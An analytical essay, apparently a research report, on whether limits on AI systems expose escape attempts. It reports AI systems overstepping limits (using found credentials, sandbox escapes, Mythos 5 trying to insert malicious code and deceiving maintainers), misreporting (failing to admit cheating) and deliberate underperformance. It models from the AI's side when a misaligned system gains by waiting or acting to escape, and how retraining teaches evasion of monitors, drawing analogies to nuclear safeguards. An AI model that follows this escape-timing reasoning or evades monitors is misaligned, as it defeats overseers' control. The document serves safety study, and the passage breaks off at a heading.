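A small calculation shows what an AI's decision to wait depends on. Suppose it has a chance *p* of a decisive escape if it tries now and a chance *q* if it tries later. In the meantime there is a chance *h* that its developers will replace it, or retrain it so that it has different aims. If it waits, its overall chance of success is (1 − *h*)*q*, so it does better to act now if

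*p* > (1 − *h*)*q*

Let *p* be 0.2 and *q* be 0.6. If *h* is 0.5, waiting gives the AI a 0.3 chance of success, which is better than 0.2, so it waits. If *h* is 0.8, waiting gives it only a 0.12 chance, so it acts now. Waiting and acting now are equally good when *h* is two thirds. The table adds two cases in which developers have changed the strength of the limit.

| Chance now (*p*) | Chance later (*q*) | Risk of replacement (*h*) | Chance if it waits | Better choice for the AI |
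|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.12 | Act now |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | Act now |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.12 | Wait |

If developers can keep the AI's chance of escaping later down to 0.3, a 50 percent risk of replacement is enough to make it try to escape now. But if they only strengthen today's barrier, so that the AI's chance of escaping now is 0.02, and the AI expects the barrier to weaken, it waits even when they will probably replace it.

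If a limit's weakness is constant, *q* equals *p*, and an AI determined to escape should act now if there is any risk of replacement. If the AI expects the limit to erode, *q* is higher than *p*, which gives it a reason to wait, and waiting requires no overt step. An AI that knows its developers have commercial reasons to loosen its limits can reasonably expect its chances of escaping to improve.

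The length of the wait also matters. If the AI faces a 10 percent risk of replacement each month, it has a 53 percent chance of lasting six months and a 28 percent chance of lasting a year. If an attempt after the wait would have a 60 percent chance of success, the AI's overall chance of escape is 32 percent with a six-month wait and 17 percent with a one-year wait. An AI with a 20 percent chance of escaping now would therefore wait six months but not a year.

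Developers may not want to provoke an early attempt. An AI that judges its odds correctly acts early only when this gives it a better chance of success. With *h* at 0.8, it succeeds 20 percent of the time if it acts now and 12 percent if it waits. In return for the extra risk, developers get a failed attempt to learn from in up to 80 percent of cases. This could be a good trade if many later models would have the same fault. To get the warning at a lower risk, developers would have to reduce the AI's later chances of success as well as its present ones.

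The model leaves out how bad failure would be for the AI and what it gains from doing its job. Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that both become important when success is uncertain. He thinks the classic argument for AI takeover depends heavily on assuming that an AI could take over so easily, and in so many ways, that it would hardly need to consider failure. Suppose the AI values success at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and continuing to do harmless work at 0.3. It would rather work if its chance of success were 0.2, but it might still act against its developers once that chance reached 0.6. Making cooperation attractive could therefore delay an attempt without preventing it.

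Carlsmith also points out that a takeover is only useful to an AI with a long enough time horizon. If an AI only cares about fetching coffee in the next five minutes, and it can't take over the world in five minutes, it has no reason to try. It also has nothing to gain from waiting, so if a restriction keeps it from the coffee, it will try to get around the restriction immediately or not at all. Restrictions should therefore be much better at exposing short-sighted systems than patient ones.

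### What an absence of catches shows

Danaher thinks the treacherous turn raises a serious epistemic problem. If a dangerous AI would behave just as well as a safe one, it seems that no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. He adds that a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. He expects Bostrom would let a large amount of reassuring evidence count against the danger, but he doesn't find this qualification in Bostrom's chapter. Critics still make similar complaints. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", in which Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu critique the 2025 book.

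Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a clean record is worth. Suppose developers start out 50 percent confident that a model is misaligned, and that their monitors never flag an aligned model. If they would by now have caught a misaligned model 40 percent of the time, the absence of a catch lowers their confidence to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5 percent

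If they would have caught it only 2 percent of the time, their confidence that the model is misaligned falls to about 49.5 percent. A clean record is very weak evidence of alignment when a misaligned model would probably have had one too.

The chance of catching a misaligned AI in an escape attempt is the chance that it makes one multiplied by the chance that someone notices. If monitors notice 80 percent of attempts and there is a 50 percent chance that a misaligned model would have tried by now, the chance of having caught it is 40 percent. If there is only a 2.5 percent chance that it would have tried, the chance of having caught it is 2 percent. Developers can measure how often their monitors detect staged attempts, but this doesn't tell them how likely a real misaligned model is to try.

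*How will we update about scheming?* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete will be scheming, meaning secretly plotting against their creators. By the same arithmetic, a clean record would lower that estimate to about 17 percent if developers had a 40 percent chance of catching a schemer, but only to 24.6 percent if they had a 2 percent chance.

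If misaligned models differ in patience, a longer clean record may add little. Suppose the initial 50 percent chance of misalignment is split equally between a hasty model and a patient one. Each round of monitoring has an 80 percent chance of catching a hasty model and no chance of catching a patient one. After one clean round, the probability of misalignment is again 37.5 percent, but a misaligned model is now five times as likely to be patient as hasty. Further clean rounds therefore lower the probability only slightly, to 34 percent after the second and never below one third.

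Danaher's worry is therefore partly right. Good behaviour is evidence against misalignment, but it can reassure people only up to a point, which depends on how likely they initially thought a patient AI was. They would need another kind of evidence to become more confident beyond that point. Carlsmith likewise says that good results, even on tests for deception, may reveal less than we would like about a system's objectives unless people understand those objectives deeply.

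### Reasons an AI might act early

Developers replace their models often, so *h* may be high. But Bostrom points out that an AI might not mind being shut down if its successor is likely to have similar goals. Suppose *h* is 0.8 and there is a chance *c* that a successor has the same aims and the same 0.6 chance of escaping. If the AI waits, the chance that its aims succeed is 0.12 + 0.48*c*, which is higher than the 0.2 chance from acting now if *c* is more than 1/6. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests varying the training data and its order between generations, so that misaligned models are less likely to share each other's aims. This would lower *c* and make waiting less attractive.

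A misaligned AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might also accept a deal. *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that people might be able to trade with an AI too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over, because it may lack other good options. In the example with *h* at 0.8 and no like-minded successor, the AI should prefer any offer it values more than a 0.2 chance of escape. If it had to reveal its aims to get the reward, developers would learn about the misalignment without an escape attempt. However, the AI would have to believe that developers would keep their promise, and an AI strong enough to take over probably wouldn't want the deal.

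An AI could also act early because it misjudges its odds. Suppose its real chance of escaping is 0.05 but it thinks the chance is 0.4. With *q* at 0.6 and *h* at 0.5, it compares 0.4 with 0.3 and tries immediately. Such an attempt fails 19 times in 20. Mistakes like this seem fairly likely, because an AI has little opportunity to practise taking on human society, and if many AIs are considering an attempt, the ones that most overestimate their chances will tend to try first.

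But an AI with such poor judgement may also carry out its attempt badly, and people could dismiss it as an ordinary malfunction. More capable AIs should make fewer of these mistakes, so these warnings may disappear as the danger grows. An AI can also err in the other direction and keep waiting when it could have escaped, in which case its developers would be lucky without knowing it.

The more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will try to escape early. If 100 AIs each have an independent 3 percent chance of trying early, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent. However, companies tend to run many copies of a few models, and identical copies are likely to make similar decisions. If all 100 always decide alike, the chance of an early attempt is only 3 percent. The copies may also turn on people at the same time. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine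 Learning Systems* warns that as people rely more on automated systems, it will eventually become impossible to recover if many of them fail together. A variety of separately trained models would give developers a better chance of seeing an early attempt, although one company's failed escape may reveal little about another company's model.

The most promising reply is that good limits can make it impossible for an AI to take over in a single move from inside them. Carlsmith emphasises that turning a desire for power into actual power is hard. An AI may need more computing power, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. It may have to improve itself by trial and error, which takes time if it depends on feedback from the physical world. If an AI needs many steps, monitors have many chances to catch it, as in the race between escape and capture.

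Yudkowsky disagrees about how much these obstacles would matter. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI with even a moderately wide channel to the outside world could gain overwhelming power without depending on human infrastructure. If he is right, limits no longer force an AI to take a long series of visible steps once it is capable enough. Carlsmith's framework gives more reason for hope about weaker systems that have only a few routes to power. Developers can block some of those routes and may be able to train the AI to be averse to others, such as deceiving people.

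Even if the AI can't make a decisive move while it is confined, it can wait until its developers release it or connect it to more systems, and act then. The reply therefore works only while the limits hold, and developers have to use that time to find better evidence about the AI's aims than its good behaviour.

### Routes with no conspicuous step

When an AI uses permitted conversation to persuade people, its developers may have a complete record of what it wrote. But the record won't contain a forbidden action to look for, so they have to judge whether the AI's advice was honest. Testing how persuasive the AI is might not help much. Danaher notes that people can hide their skills as well as their intentions, like a pool player who pretends to be bad at the game until someone places a large bet. If an AI did the same, its developers might underestimate how much scrutiny its conversations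 needed.

An AI can also do its permitted work slightly badly on purpose. *Scheming AIs* gives security-critical code as an example of work that a developer might not want a misaligned AI to do. Suppose competent reviewers of such code miss 10 percent of serious flaws, and an AI reviewer deliberately misses 12 percent. Its developers would need about 1,900 cases with known flaws to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even then, they wouldn't know whether the AI had missed the flaws on purpose.

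Finally, an AI can wait for its developers to lift its limits, as researchers do in Bostrom's imagined history. Once it is out, it might not need to hide. Carlsmith suggests that at some point misaligned systems could operate openly, perhaps with some people supporting or tolerating them. Before they loosen a limit, developers could therefore ask how likely a misaligned model would have been to produce the same record of good behavior. If that probability is 98 percent, the record gives them almost no reason to loosen the limit.

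Even a visible failure could be part of an AI's plan. Bostrom imagines an AI that doesn't mind being shut down and malfunctions in an interesting or reassuring way. The engineers study the failure, think they have learned something valuable and place more trust in the next system, which has similar goals. Such a plan seems much less likely than an ordinary mistake, because the AI would have to predict both what the engineers would conclude and what its successor would want. But the possibility is a reason for developers to be careful about treating one caught attempt as proof that they would catch others.

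### How correction can teach an AI to avoid detection

Developers can only penalise misbehaviour that they detect. If they penalise lies during training, a model that never lies and one that lies only when nobody will find out both avoid the penalty. The penalties don't favour either model, so which one training produces depends on other things, such as which habit is easier to learn. Carlsmith adds that the model may also learn from training which lies people can detect.

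Suppose a model breaks its rules in 100 out of every 10,000 runs, and monitors catch 60 of these violations. Developers retrain the model on the cases they caught. In every 10,000 runs, it now commits five violations that the monitors catch and still commits the 40 that they miss. Recorded violations have fallen by 92 percent, but actual violations have fallen by only 55 percent. The monitors used to catch 60 percent of violations and now catch 11 percent. A manager who sees only the recorded figure might decide that the model is safe enough for more access.

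This outcome isn't inevitable. Penalties might give the model a general aversion to deceiving people, in which case many of the 40 undetected violations would disappear too. Carlsmith suggests that fairly imprecise training, such as penalising clear examples of bad behaviour, could be enough for AIs that can only take over by particular means, such as hacking data centres or lying to people. An AI with many more options could find one that its training hadn't made it averse to.

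Developers could check what the model has learned by keeping a second monitor out of the training process. If the second monitor also records far fewer violations after retraining, the model has probably improved. If its count hardly changes, the model has probably only learned to evade the monitor used in training. This check works only if the second monitor catches some violations that the first misses. It also becomes less useful each time developers reject a model that fails it and train another, because they are then selecting for models that can pass both monitors.

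## The record of nuclear safeguards and physical security

Guards at nuclear sites and inspectors of national nuclear programmes have worked for decades with barriers that a determined adversary can eventually get through. Guards plan for an intruder who could reach the target in minutes, while inspectors plan for a government that may need months or years to build a weapon. Both depend on noticing the attempt in time to respond.

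### Delay after detection

Much of the method guards use comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) requires intruders to be detected early enough for guards to respond, the same condition that an AI's monitors have to meet. The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's path where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time.

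*Access Delay*, a chapter of Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook on physical protection, explains that few sites can afford a guard at every asset, so barriers have to hold the intruder until guards arrive. Only delay after the first alarm gives guards time to respond, so the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* measures delay from the first point of detection.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) works through an attack on an imaginary reactor site. The intruder needs 320 seconds in all to sabotage the plutonium there.

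| Intruder's step | Seconds needed | Chance of detection | Seconds left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer wall | 10 | 1% | 310 |
| Open ground | 124 | 1% | 186 |
| Inner fence | 10 | 1% | 176 |
| Ground next to the building | 12 | 80% | 164 |
| Building doors | 60 | 80% | 104 |
| Inside the building | 14 | 1% | 90 |
| Inner room | 45 | 95% | 45 |
| Target | 45 | 100% | 0 |

The guards take 146 seconds on average to arrive. The critical detection point is the ground next to the building, because an alarm there leaves them 164 seconds and an alarm at the doors leaves only 104. The sensors have about an 81 percent chance of detecting the intruder by the critical detection point. But the guards' average margin is only 18 seconds, their arrival time has a standard deviation of 44 seconds, and the alarm message has a 3 percent chance of not getting through. Overall, the guards have a 54 percent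 chance of interrupting the attack.

If they arrive in 90 seconds instead, their chance rises to 88 percent. Another two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 99 percent. An extra sensor on the inner fence then makes no visible difference. Two more minutes of delay at the outer wall would also have done almost nothing, because the intruder would need 440 seconds instead of 320 but would still have only 164 left after the first likely alarm.

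Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight. Sandia National Laboratories' course *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) therefore multiplies the chance of interrupting an attack by the chance of then defeating the attackers. If the guards interrupt 88 percent of attacks and win 80 percent of the resulting fights, they stop about 70 percent of attacks. A site gets the rating of the least protected route an attacker could take. The course also treats insiders as especially dangerous because their knowledge, access and authority let them bypass parts of the system.

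Mock attacks give some idea of how well this works. In 2025 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ran 33 of them at power plants and a fuel facility. It rated the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. These results are good, but the planners had defined the attackers' abilities in advance. The NRC also reports that the exercises keep revealing weaknesses that are hard to see in written security plans. It has since voted to phase out the exercises it leads at operating reactors, which it had run since 1991, according to Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*.

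### Significant quantities and timeliness

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their promises about nuclear material. It reports what it finds, leaves the response to governments, and hopes the risk of early detection will deter states. According to Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, Garcia has little faith in deterrence for protecting a site and wants enough detection and delay to stop the attacker. The IAEA has to care more about deterrence because it can't send guards to stop anyone.

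Inspectors judge how much missing material matters by the "significant quantity," roughly the amount from which the IAEA can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below 20 percent.

They also need to know how quickly a state could use the material. The IAEA estimates a conversion time for each form, which is the time needed to turn it into metal weapon components:

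| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Their pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent, or thorium | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The IAEA's traditional timeliness goals are one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for irradiated fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. The match is loose for metal, because a state that took metal just after a monthly check could finish the components about three weeks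 before the next check.

### How the 2015 agreement bought a year

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it started now, not counting the time to build the bomb itself. It depends on how much enrichment work remains and how fast the state's centrifuges can do it.

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers allowed Iran to enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and enrich with about 5,000 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges. The stockpile limit mattered because enriching uranium to 3.67 percent is most of the work of making it weapons-grade, but 300 kilograms was far too little for one bomb. The US government estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

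The limits also made a dash easier to recognise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no maximum enrichment level, so a state can enrich to 60 percent under inspection and claim a peaceful purpose. Under the agreement, anything above 3.67 percent was a violation in itself. Inspectors had daily access to the declared enrichment plants, so Iran would have had to exceed the limit in front of them or keep them out. Either would have been an overt step while Iran still had months of work to do, giving early warning as an alarm at Sandia's outer wall does.

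This advantage eroded in public view after the United States left the agreement in 2018. From 2019, Iran exceeded the agreement's limits in steps, and by 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, or up to ten significant quantities. Uranium at 60 percent has already had about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. A plant that would need a year to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium could make it from 60 percent uranium in less than a week. Inspectors reported the steps as they happened, but no single step was an attempt to rush to a bomb, and governments never restored the year of warning.

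### Open dashes and hidden routes

North Korea broke out of nuclear safeguards openly. In October 2002 the United States accused it of running a secret uranium programme. That December, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals from its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The monitoring worked, in that the breach was known within days, but the response didn't stop North Korea from testing a nuclear device in October 2006. North Korea had also pursued uranium enrichment less visibly. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that outsiders hadn't known about.

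Iraq hid its main programme from the IAEA, even though the agency regularly inspected the country's declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 war, inspectors with much wider powers found a large undeclared enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha itself. The earlier inspections could show that the declared material was still there, but they weren't designed to look for undeclared material.

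Iraq later admitted to planning a dash as well. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a rushed project to make a weapon from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Counting fuel exposes a dash only if inspectors return soon enough. They visited Iraq about twice a year, which could have left it time to use the fuel before anyone noticed it was missing. The bombing in January 1991 interrupted the project.

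The Fordow enrichment plant was another hidden route, but outsiders found this one early. Iran was building it inside a mountain near Qom. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the plant, and four days later the American, British and French leaders made it public. Their intelligence services had been watching the site. The discovery came more than two years before Fordow began enriching uranium, but the plant still went into operation. The 2015 agreement stopped enrichment there until Iran resumed it in 2019.

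Limits at declared nuclear sites therefore expose an open rush to build a weapon and any theft of material from those sites. They expose a hidden programme only if it depends on the declared one for material, equipment or people. They may even make a hidden programme more attractive, since a state that can't produce weapons material quickly at a monitored plant has more reason to build a secret one. Similarly, an alarm on an AI's sandbox won't detect an AI that achieves its goal through permitted conversation.

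Inspectors responded to Iraq by examining more of each country. In 1993, the IAEA began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which states also report on their uranium mines. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes after 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards. The 2015 agreement extended monitoring to Iran's uranium supply and centrifuge production, so a secret plant would also have needed undeclared sources of uranium and centrifuges.

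### Iran without inspectors

Iran is a current example of what happens when monitoring stops. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) publishes an IAEA report dated 13 November 2026. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA halted verification when the attacks began and then decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation in July, agreed to new inspection procedures in September and declared that agreement void in November.

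The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that inspections in Iran were almost daily before the 2025 attacks. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). That month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can't verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium. The November report came 74 weeks after the attacks began, and the conversion time for uranium of this kind is at most a few weeks.

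It is publicly known that inspectors are absent, but their absence doesn't show what Iran has done with the uranium. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that failing to verify that material is still in peaceful use is not evidence that someone has diverted it. The article also describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented them, and the IAEA still doesn't know the plant's exact location.

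### How often an inspector has to look

Mathematicians have studied how inspectors should use a small number of visits. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) works out how to spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces how this work on arms control grew into a branch of game theory with uses in auditing and environmental monitoring.

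In the simplest version, a violator gains 1 if nobody inspects and loses *b* if an inspector comes, and the inspector always recognises a violation. If the chance of an inspection is *p*, the violator's expected gain is (1 − *p*) − *pb*. Violating doesn't pay once

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *b*)

If the penalty is nine times the gain, inspecting one time in ten is enough to deter a violation. If the penalty equals the gain, the inspector has to come half the time. An inspector who notices only half of all violations has to come twice as often, so one time in ten becomes one in five.

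A fixed number of visits creates another problem, because an inspectee who counts them knows when none remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies this case with an inspector who announces a random schedule and sticks to it. With the right probabilities, the inspectee behaves legally while any inspection remains and violates after the last one. For a year with one possible violation, the table uses the paper's formula to give the chance that the inspector makes the last visit with at least a month left.

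| Inspections in 12 months | Penalty equal to the gain | Penalty nine times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52% |
| 3 | 55% | 7% |
| 6 | 18% | Under 0.1% |

If the penalty is heavy, a small chance of inspection each month is enough to deter a violation, so the inspector can save visits for later. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number of visits, so that the inspectee would never know that the last visit had passed.

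These results depend on the penalty being real. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. North Korea evidently thought it could bear the consequences. If *b* is zero, the formula requires an inspection every time, and *b* could be zero for an AI that expects its developers to replace it whatever it does.

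### Where the comparison fails

Physical limits on speed give guards and inspectors time to respond. An intruder has to cross open ground, and a state needs days or months to turn nuclear material into weapon parts. Software can copy a file or contact another computer in seconds, so developers may have no time to respond unless they build in a delay.

Copying also defeats the kind of accounting that inspectors use. They can tell that a state has removed 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store because the store is 8 kilograms short, but when an AI copies itself to another computer, nothing is missing from the first one. Recovering stolen plutonium ends the theft, whereas shutting down one copy of an AI may leave others running.

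States do interfere with monitoring, and the IAEA's list of concealment methods includes tampering with surveillance and falsifying records. But the agency's analysts and headquarters are outside the state's control. An AI, however, may run on the same computers as its monitor or help write the monitor's code. In either case, it would be more like Sandia's insider than an outside intruder.

The biggest difference may be how much the defenders know. Physicists can estimate how much plutonium a bomb needs, and Sandia's analysts can base their barrier times on tests and experience. Nobody has comparable estimates of how much computing power or access an AI would need for a decisive escape, or of how long each barrier would hold it. A new model could also make any such estimate out of date within months.

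## Controlled tests of how models behave at a limit

Researchers who run a test know where the limit is and what they told the model about it, while people investigating a real incident have to reconstruct both. Tests can therefore address fairly directly whether a blocked model takes an overt step and whether it holds back when it thinks someone is watching, which are two links in the argument. The evidence is better on the first question, and nearly all of it concerns models that were trying to finish an assigned task.

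What an escape shows about a model depends largely on whether the testers asked for it. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic instructed a version of Claude Mythos Preview to get out of a restricted sandbox. The model reached the internet, posted details of what it had done and messaged the researcher in charge, who found out about the escape from that message. The test showed that the model could escape, but not whether it would have tried without the instruction, or would have told anyone if it had a reason to keep quiet.

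### Tempting a model to leave

O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, tested whether Anthropic's models would leave a sandbox without being told to. They built 26 sandboxes and ran six models on more than 1,700 scenarios. They gave each sandbox a flaw that was easy to find, because they wanted to measure willingness to escape, not skill. The model received a routine system-administration job, which in some scenarios it couldn't finish from inside the sandbox. They placed something that would help outside, such as a file, a login credential or a service that imitated the internet. Some instructions stressed urgency or asked for a thorough search, but none gave permission to leave. Each flawed sandbox ran inside a second one that was cut off from the internet.

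According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the researchers separately recorded whether the model looked or tried to reach outside, whether it used what it found there, and whether it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. They call the last of these misaligned use.

The four newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked or reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. They went on to misaligned use in 0.6 to 1.6 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. If each model ran every scenario once, those rates amount to between 10 and 27 cases for each of the newest models and about 440 for Mythos 5.

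Some news reports, including *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), gave the misuse rates as the rates at which models tried to escape. The newest models looked or reached outside the sandbox at least 13 times as often as that. This higher rate is the relevant one for the exposure argument, because an alarm at the edge of the sandbox would go off at the first look outside. The model would have crossed a line each time, but only about 2 to 8 percent of the alarms would have involved misaligned use, so staff would still have to sort out which crossings mattered.

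Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case of misuse, in which the agent finds a credential outside the sandbox and uses it, convinced that its task permits this. The researchers take this as a sign that the model puts its task ahead of security. A blocked model may therefore take an overt step without regarding it as an escape, in which case it has no particular reason to hide it.

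### What rules and a way to report problems changed

O'Rahilly and Kaviani then described the sandbox to the models and gave them six rules. One forbade them to use credentials unrelated to the task, and another told them to stop and report if they lacked access they needed. With these instructions, attempts to reach outside fell by 68 to 96 percent. According to Anthropic's statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reproduces, the remaining rate for recent models was about 2 percent or less. Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios, according to Clubic. Since the instructions cut attempts by at least 68 percent, it must have reached outside in roughly three quarters of scenarios without them.

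Clear rules make monitoring easier. They reduce the number of escape attempts, so reviewers have fewer alarms to check. An attempt is also better evidence that something is wrong if the model has read a rule against leaving, because without one it may have misunderstood how far its task extended.

The researchers also gave the models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, which lowered the rate of reaching outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. The tool gives a model that can't finish its work a useful alternative to giving up or breaking the limit. A third safeguard, auto mode, checks each command before it runs. The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* reports that with the safeguards combined, five of the six models showed no misaligned use and Mythos 5 showed 0.1 percent. But two models completed around 9 percent fewer tasks, which gives developers a commercial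 reason to leave some safeguards out.

Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting, and Anthropic says the rates don't estimate how often models would cross limits in ordinary use. The company can't fully explain the improvement. It attributes part of it to training that discourages models from crossing limits, but says this isn't enough to account for Mythos 5.2's result. Training on similar situations might have taught the models a general respect for limits, or only how to behave in situations like these. The bait was useful mainly for the assigned task, so the results provide little evidence of how a model with its own aims would behave.

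Models from other companies cross limits too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It defined cheating as any out-of-scope or prohibited action that a model takes to achieve its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. The models often failed to admit it when AISI questioned them afterwards, so asking a model what it did is a poor substitute for recording its actions.

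### What happened when the internet was open

AISI's most detailed evidence comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to break into. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and deceived people in the process. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

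The report gives the number of runs for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that Sol's two actions came from a single run. The other figures in this table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent. With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 10 to 36 percent for Mythos 5 and 0.1 to 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. They are probably still too narrow, because they were calculated as if the runs were independent, but one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The other five models never overstepped, but they averaged only about nine runs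 each. Their records aren't very informative, because a model that oversteps one time in five has a 13 percent chance of getting through nine runs without doing so.

AISI stresses that this was not a sandbox escape. The agents already had internet access, and none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had limited what the agents were authorised to do, but no technical barrier enforced those limits. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do with their internet access.

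The open connection made the behaviour harder to notice. It began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't see unusual data leaving a test system until the morning of 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, not from a tool designed to watch the test. With a list of approved download sites, AISI could have been alerted on the first day. AISI has since said it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. The case supports the exposure argument by showing that, without the restriction, such behaviour can go unnoticed for days.

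It is less clear what the agents were responding to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

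### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 AISI studied similar behaviour in a simulation. It found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In Astra's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for one test, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

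Both results could be right. A completed attack requires ability as well as willingness. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 36 percent of runs, and the weaker one succeeds in one of six attempts and the stronger one in five of six. They would complete attacks in 6 and 30 percent of runs, and the difference would come entirely from skill. Astra's higher rate could partly reflect skill too. Astra may also respect a clearly stated target but behave worse in a less familiar situation. Anthropic similarly warns that when researchers audit models by searching for interesting failures, one model may fail less often only because the researchers haven't found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

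AISI's result is the more worrying one for someone deciding how much access to give Astra, because a restriction has to hold in situations the developer didn't anticipate. But the result doesn't establish that Astra is more inclined than its predecessor to break limits in general. Researchers could separate willingness from skill by comparing how often each model tried to break a limit, whether or not it succeeded.

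### How often models suspect a test

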